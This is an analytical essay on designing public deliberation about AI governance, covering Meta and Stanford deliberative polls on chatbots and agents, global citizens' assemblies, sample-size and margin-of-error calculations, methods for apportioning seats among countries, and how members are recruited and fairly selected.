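The overall effect looks more modest when participants are compared with the control group. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 proposals in each of four countries and found a statistically significant effect in 30 of the 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven. So the discussions changed opinions, but on most proposals the change was too small to detect.

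The participants may also not have been typical, although Chang and colleagues call them "highly representative" and generalise the results to each country's whole population. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed ended up taking part, and about 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. A Pew Research Center survey from July 2023 found that about 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain a 40-point gap. The organisers weighted the results for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this doesn't correct for an unusual interest in AI.

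In Germany, participants and the control group differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Chang and colleagues consider these differences small, but the largest, 1.1 points on the ten-point scale, exceeds the largest effect they report for Germany, about 1.0 point. That effect was on support for chatbots relying mainly on sources from the user's own country. Support rose by about half a point among participants and fell by about half a point in the control group, which had started out more favourable. Some of this effect is probably regression to the mean in both groups.

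Meta is vague about what it did with the results. It credits the bullying poll with a direct role in "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. The poll concentrated on members-only spaces, so the tool doesn't obviously address its main findings. *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the chatbot poll guided Meta's notifications to users, its approach to what chatbots remember and its decision to give AI agents a more neutral default style. These changes fit the results, but it is hard to know whether Meta would have made them anyway. Meta's account is also selective, since it doesn't mention that more than 70% of participants in every country wanted chatbots trained to offer friendly companionship only, not romance.

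Later polls were about AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes an October 2024 poll in which 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how agents should interact with users and how far they should act on their own initiative. In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for an "industry-wide" forum with 503 people from India and the United States. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

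The Stanford lab's summary gives no before-and-after percentages for the 2025 forum, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* doesn't name any product that changed as a result. The lab announced a larger forum with more companies for 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

All of these polls were about how products should behave. None of the guiding questions Meta lists is about whether companies should build more capable systems. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews projects paid for by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company is unlikely to ask the public whether it should stop building more capable systems, so someone else would have to commission a poll on the limits of advanced AI.

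### The planned poll of 10,000 people

The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab helped to launch, planned to poll 10,000 people in more than 100 countries. This would have been the first worldwide deliberative poll on how to govern AI, but it doesn't seem to have taken place. In the summer of 2026, the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* listed the lab's polls on technology, including the forums with Meta, a national poll in Taiwan and one on AI in schools. None was on that scale.

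The difficulty may be recruitment. If 9.4% of the people interviewed take part, as in the chatbot poll, 10,000 participants would require more than 106,000 first interviews, in countries where many people don't belong to an online panel. Even a poll in a single country can lose many respondents. Serban, in *Deliberating AI in India*, describes a poll that began with 1,068 respondents. Of these, 570 entered the participant and control groups, and 271 completed the survey after the deliberation.

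### How many people are enough

The margin of error measures how far a sample is likely to be from the population just by bad luck. At 95% confidence, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who hold an opinion and n is the size of the sample. If pollsters drew many samples, about 95 in 100 would land within this distance of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split. For 100 people it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or 9.8 percentage points, and for 1,000 people it is 3.1 points. Since n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.

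The formula assumes that the people in the sample are independent of each other, but people from the same town tend to think alike, and so do people who have just spent a weekend talking to each other. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the margin by the square root of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ (rho) measures how similar they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). The next table uses a fairly low ρ of 0.05 as an illustration; it was not measured in any of these projects.

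| Participants | Independent people | Discussion groups of 10 | Local sites of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±11.8 points | ±23.9 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±5.9 points | ±12.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±3.7 points | ±7.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.2 points | ±2.4 points |

On these assumptions, 10,000 people at 100 local sites give a worldwide estimate about as precise as one from 1,700 independent people. The two global assemblies avoided geographical clustering because each member came from a different location, but members still influenced one another once the sessions began.

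A larger sample does not correct for bias in who agrees to take part. If people who accept an invitation to discuss AI are ten points more favourable to it than the population as a whole, a poll of 10,000 will overstate support by about ten points, despite its small margin of error. A commissioner with money to spare should probably spend it on persuading reluctant people to take part before paying for a larger sample.

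A hundred people are enough for another purpose, hearing most of the views that exist. If 3% of humanity hold a view, the chance that a random group of 100 includes nobody who holds it is 0.97^100, or about 5%. For a view that 1% hold, the chance is 37%. An assembly of 100 will therefore miss some rare experiences, but it will almost always include the common objections to a proposal. Doubling the assembly to 200 members would cut the chance of missing the 1% view to 13% and cost about $500,000 more.

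### Why an assembly can't measure opinion and a poll can't draft

Suppose that 55 of 100 assembly members vote for a legal limit on how capable AI may become. Even if the members were a perfect random sample, support worldwide could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%, so we couldn't tell from the vote which side has the majority. Estimates for single countries would be even less precise. A country with 18 of the 100 seats, roughly India's share of the world's population, would have a margin of error of 23 points, and most countries would have one seat or none, depending on how the organisers divide the seats.

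A bigger assembly would reduce this problem, but members would still stop being typical as soon as they started learning. The 2021 assembly was meant to inform its members, and by the end they had spent 68 hours on the climate, which almost nobody else in the world had done. Each of the 2026 food recommendations won at least 85% support, which shows that people from about 60 countries and territories could agree on them after studying the subject together, but not that 85% of humanity agrees with them. Governments looking for common ground may find this more useful than a survey. A different 105 people might have reached other conclusions, though, and nobody has run two global assemblies side by side on the same question to find out.

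A deliberative poll has the opposite limitation. Participants rate proposals from a fixed list and can't amend them, because the second survey has to repeat the first. They rate each proposal separately, so their answers don't have to be consistent. After the chatbot poll, 65% of Brazilian participants thought chatbots should use data such as people's online activity to personalise their replies, but 61% thought chatbots should prioritise standard replies that don't rely on such data. At least a quarter of the Brazilian participants must have supported both. A poll just reports both majorities, and Meta could cite whichever it preferred. An assembly that noticed the conflict would have had to choose between the proposals or work out when each applies.

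Deliberative polls are also less international than they look. Participants in the chatbot poll talked only to people from their own country, and Chang and colleagues advise readers to treat it as four independent deliberations. In this respect, the poll resembles World Wide Views more than a global assembly. Organisers who want Brazilians and Germans to work out a common position need to have them talk to each other.

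### When and how to combine them

The right format depends mostly on how far the debate has got. If a government or a group of companies already has a written proposal and wants to know whether the public would accept it, a deliberative poll is enough. If the options are vague or were written by people with an interest in the outcome, an assembly should write new ones. Local dialogues are best for finding out what people in different places worry about, and for involving far more people than an assembly can. Combining formats makes sense when the recommendations are meant to change what powerful governments do, because those governments will ask both whether the proposals are workable and whether anyone beyond the assembly supports them.

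Campaigners already favour combining formats. Citizens' Track on AI wants both community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to feed into international AI governance. Landemore's plan starts with chatbots and ends with an assembly. A deliberative poll is best suited to testing the final text with a fresh sample of the public, but neither plan has a separate stage for this.

A combination for AI could use the question "What limits, if any, should there be on how capable AI becomes, and who should decide when to change them?" It would take about nine months:

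1. **Local dialogues, months 1 to 3.** Two hundred community groups of about 20 people, 4,000 in all, discuss the question. Each group submits its main hopes and fears and any proposals, with reasons. The organisers publish everything but no percentages, because the groups aren't a random sample.
2. **Global assembly, months 4 to 6.** One hundred members chosen by lottery read a summary of the local results, question experts and draft about a dozen recommendations. They also write down the best alternative to each one that they considered and rejected.
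3. **Deliberative poll, months 7 and 8.** Pollsters put the recommendations and the rejected alternatives to 400 people in each of ten countries, with control groups of the same size. People who took part in the earlier stages can't join.
4. **Final session, month 9.** The assembly meets again for a weekend, revises its text in the light of the poll and votes. The organisers publish the poll results next to the recommendations.

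The order matters because the assembly would draw on the local dialogues, and the poll would test the assembly's finished proposals. With discussion groups of ten, the margin of error for each country would be about six percentage points, enough to distinguish 60% support from 50% but not from 55%. The control groups would show what people think without a briefing, which politicians care about because their voters won't have had one.

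The poll would be the hardest part to organise. At the participation rate of the chatbot poll, recruiting 4,000 participants would take about 42,000 first interviews. The ten countries should include the United States and China, where most of the leading companies are, but the 32-country poll didn't cover China, and a new poll might not be able to either. If the Chinese authorities refuse permission, the organisers should publish the results for nine countries and not call them the opinion of the world. If money runs short, an ordinary survey of 1,000 people per country could replace the poll. It would cost much less but only measure first reactions.

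The organisers should settle in advance what happens if the poll and the assembly disagree. A workable rule would require the assembly to reconsider any recommendation that wins a majority of poll participants in fewer than seven of the ten countries. Members could keep the recommendation if they explained why in the final text. A stricter rule would turn the poll into a veto and make the assembly cautious from the start. Without a rule, each government could quote whichever result it liked better.

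## Dividing the seats among countries

The UN has 193 member states, so an assembly of 100 can't have a member from each. An assembly of 200 could, but only if India, with 1.4 billion people, got about as many seats as Tuvalu, with about 10,000. For both global assemblies, organisers picked places on a map at random, so chance decided which countries took part and, for the most part, how many seats each got.

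### How the location lottery works

The 2021 organisers published their code and streamed the draw live on Facebook. It had four steps:

1. The organisers took a NASA database of population density, which shows how many people live in each part of the world.
2. An algorithm picked a point at random, with a preference for crowded places. An area with 20 million people was twenty times as likely to come up as an area with one million.
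3. The algorithm repeated this until it had 100 points. A cap prevented countries with very large populations from getting too many.
4. The organisers looked for a community host within 200 kilometres of each point.

Without the cap, this procedure gives everyone on Earth the same chance of being chosen. A city with N of the world's W inhabitants is drawn with probability N/W, and if the host then picks one resident at random, each has a chance of 1/N. Multiplying the two gives 1/W, which is the same in Shanghai as in a village. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz et al., 2025) studies this problem for countries such as Germany, where municipalities hold people's contact details and organisers can only recruit from a limited number of municipalities. Its algorithms keep the number of cities small and everyone's chance equal. Giving each resident a 1/N chance is harder for a global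 assembly, because no host has a list of everybody within 200 kilometres.

The draw gave China and India 18 seats each, the United States five and Indonesia four. Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria got three each, and Bangladesh, Russia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo got two each. Another 38 countries and territories got one each, bringing the number with seats to 49.

China had 18.2% of the world's population and India 17.8%, so the 18 seats each received match their shares almost exactly. Chance alone would rarely produce such a close match, because China's total in 100 independent draws would typically differ from 18 by three or four. The cap therefore probably stopped both countries at 18. A cap this close to a country's share can only lower its average number of seats, because it rules out totals above the cap but still allows totals below it. China would lose more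 than one seat on average.

Smaller countries depended far more on luck. Singapore and the Palestinian territories, each with 0.07% of the world's population, both got a seat, while Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, each with more than 1%, got none. According to the population shares that Curato and colleagues list, the 49 countries and territories with members contained about 78% of humanity, so about 1.7 billion people lived in a country without one.

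The lottery represented continents much better than countries. Democracy International's *Global Assembly* reports that 60 of the 100 members came from Asia and 17 from Africa, very close to those continents' shares of the world's population. It also reports that 70 members earned ten dollars a day or less.

No Pacific island state came up in 2021, nor did Haiti or the Bahamas, although climate change threatens all of them. The evaluators recommended that future assemblies make sure to include people from the most affected areas, and the 2026 organisers changed the lottery accordingly. They kept the NASA data and a "near-equal chance" for everyone, but the Global Citizens' Assembly lists three adjustments:

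- There were maximum quotas for UN regions as well as for countries.
- The members had to come from at least 60 countries.
- The most climate-vulnerable countries got a slightly higher allowance.

The 60-country minimum may have mattered more than the climate allowance. In 2021, 51 of the 100 seats went to countries that already had one. With 105 seats and at least 60 countries, no more than 45 seats could go to countries that already had one, which left fewer for the largest countries. The organiser Rich Wilson wrote for Democracy Without Borders that small island states took part this time.

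### How often a country gets no seat

A lottery can miss a small country, just as it can miss a rare opinion. If the country has a share p of the world's population and the organisers make n independent draws, the chance of missing it is (1 − p)^n. The table gives this chance for three country sizes and three assembly sizes.

| Share of world population | Example | No seat out of 100 | No seat out of 300 | No seat out of 1,000 |
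|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Germany | 37% | 5% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | Sierra Leone | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | Fiji | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The Pacific's absence in 2021 was to be expected. The Pacific island states together have roughly 13 million people, most of them in Papua New Guinea, so a draw of 100 points will miss the whole group about 85% of the time.

To be 95% sure of a seat, a country needs about 3% of the world's population if there are 100 seats, 1% if there are 300, and 0.3% if there are 1,000. Only China, India, the United States and Indonesia were above 3% in 2021. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* mentions the hope of one day drawing 1,000 points. At about $5,000 per extra member, going from 100 seats to 300 would cost another $1 million, and going from 100 to 1,000 would cost another $4.5 million. Having 300 seats would make countries the size of Germany or Vietnam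 about 95% sure of a seat at a price that a few foundations could pay, but no affordable number of seats would do the same for Fiji.

### A draw that depends less on luck

Using chance only to allocate fractions of a seat would protect medium-sized countries with a smaller trade-off. The mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed this method for parliaments in 2004. In *Monotone Randomized Apportionment*, Correa, Gölz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a party that deserves 8.4 seats out of 100. It gets 8 for certain and has a 40% chance of a ninth, so it would average 8.4 over many draws.

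The fractions have to be settled in a single random draw so that the seats add up to the right total. Suppose three countries have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of a seat left over, which adds up to one seat. Grimmett's method lays the fractions end to end as segments on a number line, then shifts them all to the right by the same random amount between 0 and 1. The country whose segment then covers a whole number gets the seat. With a shift of 0.6, for example, the first segment runs from 0.6 to 1.1 and covers the number 1, so the first country gets the seat. A segment's chance of covering a whole number is proportional to its length.

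Applied to the 2021 populations, this would have guaranteed at least one seat to each of the 19 countries with 1% or more of the world's people, including Japan, Mexico and Vietnam. It would have fixed 61 of the 100 seats in advance and left 39 to chance. China would have had 18 or 19 seats and India 17 or 18, so neither would have needed a cap. Listing the countries by region would also have kept each region's total within about one seat of its exact share. Sierra Leone would still have had only a 10% chance of a seat.

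Correa and colleagues show that under this method a coalition can lose votes and gain a chance of a majority that it didn't have before, as three left-wing parties do in their example. They recommend drawing the fractions by Sampford sampling, which avoids some paradoxes of this kind. The flaw matters less for an assembly, because countries can't shift their populations to win seats and members don't vote in national blocs. The organisers of an assembly on AI could use either version of the method. They would first draw the number of seats for each country and then draw that many points inside it, weighted by population as before.

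### Proportional, equal or in between

All these lotteries are designed to allocate seats in proportion to population. The UN General Assembly instead gives each state one vote. If a citizens' assembly gave one seat to each of the 193 member states, China and India together would hold about 1% of the seats despite having 36% of the world's people.

Between these rules lies a family of compromises in which a country's seats grow with its population raised to a power a:

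seats = total seats × (country's population)^a / (sum of all countries' populations^a)

With a = 1, seats are proportional to population, and with a = 0, every country gets the same number. The square root rule is a = 0.5. The table divides 100 seats among four countries, using their 2020 shares of the world's population. India's share is 17.77%, and the square root of 17.77 is 4.22. The four countries' square roots add up to 7.62, so under the square root rule India gets 4.22 / 7.62 of the seats, or about 55.

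| | Share of world population | Proportional | Power of 0.8 | Square root | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.77% | 76.7 | 69.5 | 55.3 | 25 |
| United States | 4.26% | 18.4 | 22.2 | 27.1 | 25 |
| Germany | 1.05% | 4.5 | 7.2 | 13.4 | 25 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.10% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 25 |
| Chance of a Sierra Leonean relative to an Indian | | the same | 2.8 times | 13 times | 178 times |

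The last row shows the drawback of each rule. Even the square-root rule, which seems moderate, makes a person in Sierra Leone 13 times as likely to sit in the assembly as a person in India, who may be just as poor and just as far from any AI company. If the organisers had used this rule to divide the 100 seats among the same 49 countries, China and India would have had about nine each instead of 18.

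The best-known argument for square-root weights applies to councils where each country casts a single block vote. Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, showed in 1946 that a voter's chance of tipping a national decision shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. Weights that grow with the square root offset this, giving people in every country the same influence. Assembly members vote as individuals, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

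Another argument, a political one, is that small countries won't respect a body in which they hardly appear. The European Parliament's seat allocation reflects this concern, since Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta but only 16 times as many seats. But the Parliament's members represent their countries' voters in a way that people chosen by lottery do not. Raising population to a mild power such as 0.8 would be easier to defend than using the square root. The simplest way to include more countries, though, is a minimum like the 2026 one, because the public can easily understand it.

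### Who is most affected by AI

Proportional seats treat everyone's stake in AI as equal. This fits the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision may affect should be able to influence it. *The Global Climate Assembly* (De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) describes the principle as widely accepted but notes that critics find it too expansive and too vague. One critic, Afsahi, would replace it with a "most-deeply affected" principle.

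The public may agree with Afsahi. Researchers described a climate assembly to about 3,000 people in the UK. They told some that all its members would be chosen at random, and others that half the seats would go to the people most affected by climate change or climate policy, such as young people or energy workers. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected* reports that respondents considered the assembly with reserved seats more legitimate, which the researchers had not expected. The resulting article, *Is sortition the ideal?* (2026), draws on two preregistered experiments.

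This is good evidence against the assumption that people consider only a pure lottery fair. It is weaker evidence about a global assembly on AI, because the respondents all lived in one country and were judging climate assemblies, where the affected groups are fairly familiar. If "affected by policy" qualifies energy workers for seats, it would also qualify AI company staff, whose jobs depend on whether their companies are allowed to build larger models. Critics of the industry would probably not want those staff to have 20 seats.

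The 2021 members also wanted the people most affected to have more influence. *Global Assembly demands climate action* quotes their list, which names the least developed countries, disadvantaged social groups, indigenous peoples, women and children, and small farmers. Women and children alone are nearly two-thirds of humanity, so a rule based on this list would give most people more influence than the rest.

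On AI there are at least four candidates for extra seats:

- **Data workers.** These are the people who label examples and filter disturbing material so that companies can train their models. If there are 10 million of them, an assembly of 100 will include none about 89% of the time. They know things about the industry that other members don't, which makes this the best case of the four.
- **People in exposed jobs.** Translators, programmers and call-centre workers have an obvious stake. But forecasts of which jobs AI will replace keep changing, and many of the exposed jobs are in offices, so a quota could shift seats towards richer countries.
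- **Small states.** Most of them use AI that foreign companies build, and they have little power to regulate it alone. However, size is a poor guide to need. The UN's list of small island developing states includes Singapore, which is rich and good at regulating technology. The list also includes Cuba and the Dominican Republic, so in 2021 this group had three seats, although it has less than 1% of the world's population.
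- **The young.** They will live with the consequences longest. The 2021 assembly matched its members to the world's population aged 15 and over and so gave 20 seats to people under 25. Children under 15, about a quarter of humanity, had none. If the youngest members also stood in for these children, they would get about 40 seats.

Choosing among these groups means taking a side in the debate the assembly is supposed to have. Someone who worries mainly about jobs will want seats for call-centre workers, while someone who worries about people losing control of AI will see no reason for extra seats, since everyone would lose about equally. The best rule therefore depends on the assembly's remit. An assembly on limits to AI capabilities should start from "one person, one chance", while one on working conditions in the AI industry should reserve seats for data workers.

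Reserving seats for some groups lowers everyone else's chance of being drawn, and the size of the effect depends on how many seats are reserved. If half the seats of a global assembly went to groups totalling 400 million people, everyone else's chance would halve, and a member of those groups would be about 20 times as likely to take part as anyone else. Reserving ten seats would reduce everyone else's chance by only a tenth. Organisers could also invite data workers to share what they know as witnesses, without votes. But a witness can't object when the members drop a point from the final text, so a few reserved seats for data workers are defensible even on a broad question. The independent board should name the groups before the draw, because afterwards every choice would look like an attempt to correct the result.

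### The United States and China

The United States and China together held 23 of the 100 seats in 2021. This followed the proportional rule, since they have about 22.5% of the world's population, but it is awkward for an assembly on AI because most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries.

Citizens of other countries may think the American and Chinese share of seats is too high, because Americans and Chinese already have more influence over the companies developing advanced AI through their governments, as employees and as investors. But giving the two countries fewer seats would punish a farmer in Gansu for living in the same country as DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, even though the farmer has no more control over it than a farmer in Peru does.

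In Washington, the complaint would more likely be that Americans had five seats and Chinese people 18. Landemore and Tang want the assembly to be a witness that both governments believe, and a ratio of almost four to one makes that harder. Allocating seats by the square root of population would reduce it to about two to one. Giving each country ten seats would make an American more than four times as likely to be chosen as a Chinese person, and people would see those 20 members as two national teams. It would be better to keep the proportional rule but limit how far chance can change a country's total. If 100 members were drawn independently, the United States would have a 7% chance of getting one member or none, and an American president could use that outcome to dismiss the result. Grimmett's method would guarantee the country four or five members.

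Sortition also has a diplomatic advantage. De Pryck and colleagues summarise a 2011 argument by Dryzek and others that neither the United States nor China would accept an elected world parliament. The United States would resist a challenge to its own democratic institutions, and China, which has no competitive national elections, might see a threat to its sovereignty. A lottery doesn't require either country to change how it chooses its leaders, but the Chinese authorities would still have to let 18 people talk freely with foreigners about limits on AI. Without those 18 people, almost a fifth of humanity would be unrepresented.

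### Whether nationality is the right unit

The location lottery uses where people live, not their nationality, so a Nepali construction worker in Qatar would take up a Qatari point. About 300 million people live outside the country where they were born, so an assembly of 100 should include three or four of them. Using residence is reasonable for AI because the law that applies to people's use of a chatbot usually depends on where they are.

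WCA, a project for a world citizens' assembly, would go further and draw members by region instead of by nation-state, so that they bring their own experience rather than a national agenda. This approach has some merit because national totals hide differences within countries. A software engineer in Bangalore and a data worker in rural Bihar both count as Indian, but the engineer probably has more in common with colleagues in California than with the data worker. However, regional totals hide even more differences, and someone has to set the boundaries of regions such as Asia.

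Some communities may object to counting individuals at all. Equality by Lot's *Just sortition, communitarian deliberation* (2025) introduces fieldwork on what people in Zambezia, a province of Mozambique, thought of sortition in connection with the climate assembly. One criticism the researchers discuss is that a lottery challenges traditional structures of representation. People who expect an elder to speak for their village may find it less fair than the organisers do to give a seat to a randomly chosen neighbour.

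Countries still matter in practice because governments make the laws on AI. A minister in Jakarta who receives the recommendations will want to know whether any Indonesians helped write them. The organisers can answer that from the list of locations, without having asked the members to speak for Indonesia.

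## Recruiting and selecting the members

After the location lottery selects 100 points on a map, organisers need to find people who live near them. In 2021, about 100 local organisations, called community hosts, recruited 675 candidates, and a second lottery selected 100 of them, or about one in seven. Computers ran both lotteries, but the hosts decided whom to approach as candidates, and most of the problems arose at that stage.

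### How hosts found candidates in 2021

In the Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts*, the organisers asked each host to recruit four to six people, half men and half women, on the street or by knocking on doors. According to *How we will select the participants*, they chose this method because hosts can use it anywhere and it doesn't favour people who own a mobile phone or have a formal address. A separate protocol required at least two degrees of separation between host and candidate, so hosts could recruit a friend of a friend but not a friend.

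Several hosts broke this rule. Members told Curato and colleagues that they knew their host from a language course or from working together in a civil society organisation, and some called their host a friend. The hosts had good reasons for turning to people they knew. Covid lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places, hosts under authoritarian governments found it hard to approach strangers about an online political event, and stopping people in the street seemed dangerous in high-crime cities. "Maybe in Europe you can do it, but here, no," said a host in Latin America, who recommended asking relatives or the father of one's household help.

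Hosts also struggled to recruit elderly people and people who doubted climate change, although they were supposed to find two doubters for every four people who considered it an emergency. Some hosts were based a long way from their point. The rules let them recruit anywhere within 200 kilometres of it, an area nearly the size of Greece, so a host in a capital city could fill a rural place with city people.

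The Global Assembly's organisers give a more favourable account, saying that hosts recruited mostly by talking to people on the street and knocking on doors. Both accounts could be true. The evaluators' 48 interviews included organisers and facilitators as well as members, and the evaluators deliberately focused on members from disadvantaged backgrounds, such as people in conflict zones and high-crime areas, where recruiting strangers was hardest. The interviews establish that hosts in several places recruited people they knew, but not how many of the 100 members were recruited this way.

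### Is it a problem if the host knows the candidates?

Curato and colleagues offer two readings of recruitment through personal networks and don't choose between them. The first is that it is unfair because it favours people with good connections, especially those who already have dealings with campaign groups and charities. One of the assembly's founding partners accepted that recruitment had fallen short but told the evaluators that "perfection is the enemy of the good". The second reading is that the designers' idea of a lottery is at fault. In a close-knit community the host will inevitably know the candidates, and an impersonal procedure that suits a large European city may be impossible there.

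The second reading explains why hosts acted as they did, but it doesn't remove the bias. Both readings put too much weight on acquaintance. A host can know every candidate and still run a fair lottery. In a village of 300 adults, for example, the host could number the households and an organiser in another country could draw 20 of the numbers. The host would know everyone drawn but would have had no say in who they were. The two-degree rule would disqualify this village, yet a host in a big city could satisfy it by asking a friend for a few names. A better rule would bar hosts from choosing whom they approach.

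Where knocking on doors is unsafe, hosts could phone randomly generated numbers instead. This excludes people without phones, whom the 2021 organisers particularly wanted to reach, so it should be the exception. Candidates should live close to the drawn point, perhaps within 20 kilometres, unless the area is nearly empty.

Hosts' social networks matter more for an assembly on AI than they did for the one on climate. The 2021 organisers listed co-working spaces and innovation hubs among the organisations that could serve as hosts. People who run an innovation hub are likely to know many programmers and few people who have never used a chatbot.

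### How closely the members matched the world

The second lottery matched the members to the world's population on four characteristics besides geography. Curato and colleagues give the targets and the results:

| | Target | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 49.6% | 50% |
| Male | 50.4% | 49% |
| Other or non-binary | none set | 1% |
| Under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| 25 to 39 | 30.1% | 31% |
| 40 to 59 | 31.1% | 32% |
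| 60 and over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never attended school, or left before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left school at 12 to 19 | 51.5% | 47% |
| Left education at 20 or over | 16.0% | 21% |
| Climate change is a global crisis: yes | 58.9% | 60% |
| Climate change is a global crisis: no | 33.1% | 32% |
| Climate change is a global crisis: don't know | 8.0% | 8% |

The match is very good, and the largest error is five extra seats for the most educated group. But the table is poor evidence that recruitment was random. The software will meet any quota that the pool allows, so even a pool made up entirely of the hosts' friends could produce a good match if they had the right mix of ages and years of schooling. Nobody set a quota for living in the countryside or for having no ties to campaign groups.

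The climate figures are the least reassuring. A third of the members had answered that climate change was not a global crisis, yet nobody denied climate change in the discussions. These members may have changed their minds or kept quiet, but it is at least as likely that the question did not measure scepticism. Many members told the evaluators that they had known too little about climate change to give a meaningful answer, and someone can favour strong action but dislike the word "crisis".

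### What changed in 2026

Hosts for the food assembly had more time than those in 2021 and looked for more people. The 2021 organisers drew the points in the summer and wanted the candidates by 8 September. In 2025 the Global Citizens' Assembly allowed September to December for finding hosts and candidates, and asked for five to ten candidates per point. Regional leads recruited the hosts, much as the cluster facilitators had in 2021. Corganisers' *Global Citizen's Assembly* (2026) describes this work for North America and the UK.

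The characteristics used in the second lottery also changed. The Global Citizens' Assembly lists age, gender, geography, income, education and "lived experience". Income is a useful addition, but lived experience can't be an ordinary quota because there are no world statistics to match it against. The list doesn't include attitude to climate change. That makes sense if the 2021 question measured so little, but without any attitude quota a panel may lean heavily to one side without anyone knowing.

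A larger pool makes quotas easier to meet, but it doesn't make recruitment more random unless hosts approach people differently. The available cases suggest that local organisations still had a good deal of discretion. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly, Anna Mbabazi, a farmer in Uganda, was invited by phone to apply after organisers and local partners had identified possible candidates. Another member, from Colombia, was a leader of the Wayúu, an indigenous people. A lottery will sometimes pick a community leader, but leaders are also the people a local organisation is most likely to know.

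### How the selection algorithm works

The software for the second lottery has to pick one candidate from each point so that the group meets the quotas. With 675 candidates at 100 points, there are up to about 10^83 possible groups, and most miss at least one quota. Many will still qualify, so the organisers need a fair way to choose among them.

A small example shows what "fair" means here. Suppose there are three places, Accra, Lima and Hanoi, with two candidates each. In every place, one candidate has used an AI chatbot and the other hasn't. The panel takes one person from each place, and at least two of the three must be non-users. Of the eight possible panels, four meet this quota:

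| Accra | Lima | Hanoi | Chance in a simple draw | Chance in a fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-user | Non-user | Non-user | 1/4 | 0 |
| User | Non-user | Non-user | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Non-user | User | Non-user | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Non-user | Non-user | User | 1/4 | 1/3 |

In the simple draw, organisers pick a candidate at random in each place and start again if the panel misses the quota. Each user is in one of the four valid panels and so has a 25% chance of a seat, while each non-user has a 75% chance. The fair draw never uses the panel made up only of non-users, which raises each user's chance to 33% and lowers each non-user's to 67%. No lottery can raise the lowest chance any further, because a valid panel contains at most one user, so the three users' chances can't add up to more than 100%.

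Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues published a method for selecting the members of real assemblies fairly in *Nature* in 2021. It makes the smallest chance any volunteer has of being selected as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Because 10^83 panels are too many to list, the software starts with a few valid ones and works out the best chances they allow. It then searches for another panel that would improve the result, and stops when there is none. On data from ten past assemblies, this was considerably fairer than the method organisers had used before, which left some volunteers with almost no chance. The 2021 Global Assembly used Stratify Select, free software from the Sortition Foundation. A global assembly on AI should use Flanigan and colleagues' method and publish the smallest chance that any volunteer had.

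The algorithm can't correct for a bad pool. Suppose the host in Hanoi works at a technology hub and brings two users. The only valid panels then combine the non-users from Accra and Lima with one of the two people from Hanoi. The users in Accra and Lima have no chance of selection, although their hosts did nothing wrong.

Organisers working in far easier conditions also run short of suitable volunteers. CEPARE, an education research centre at the University of Southern Maine, used Panelot, a tool that implements the fair method, to choose members for a citizens' assembly on education in June 2026. The organisers asked community organisations for more volunteers to fill the gaps that remained after the lottery closed. This is a sensible way to fill seats, but it brings back the problem of networks. A global assembly would therefore do better to reopen recruitment at the affected points under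 the original rules.

Quotas also give candidates a reason to lie. If the user in Accra claims never to have used a chatbot, the fair draw gives this candidate a 50% chance of selection instead of 33%. In 2021 the organisers told the hosts how many believers and doubters to find, so the hosts knew which answers they needed. An AI assembly should not tell hosts the attitude quotas, and candidates should answer the questions before learning how their answers affect selection.

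### Which characteristics to match for AI

Age, gender, education and income should remain selection criteria. For an assembly on AI, the organisers also have to decide whether to match members' attitudes, use of AI, internet access and occupations. Matching each characteristic separately is much easier than matching every combination. Two genders, four age groups, three levels of education and five answers to an attitude question make 120 combinations, which is more than the number of seats. Even with separate matching, each added quota rules out more possible panels and makes some candidates' chances of selection more unequal, so the organisers need a good reason for each one.

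The obvious AI version of the 2021 question, "Do you think AI is a threat to humanity?", would repeat the earlier mistake. A "no" could come from an optimist, somebody who worries about jobs but not extinction, or somebody who has never thought about it. Candidates would also see from the wording what answer the organisers seem to expect. Curato and colleagues suggest using images instead of text to find out whether climate change matters to people. That could work for floods and droughts, but most pictures of AI show robots, so people would be reacting to science fiction.

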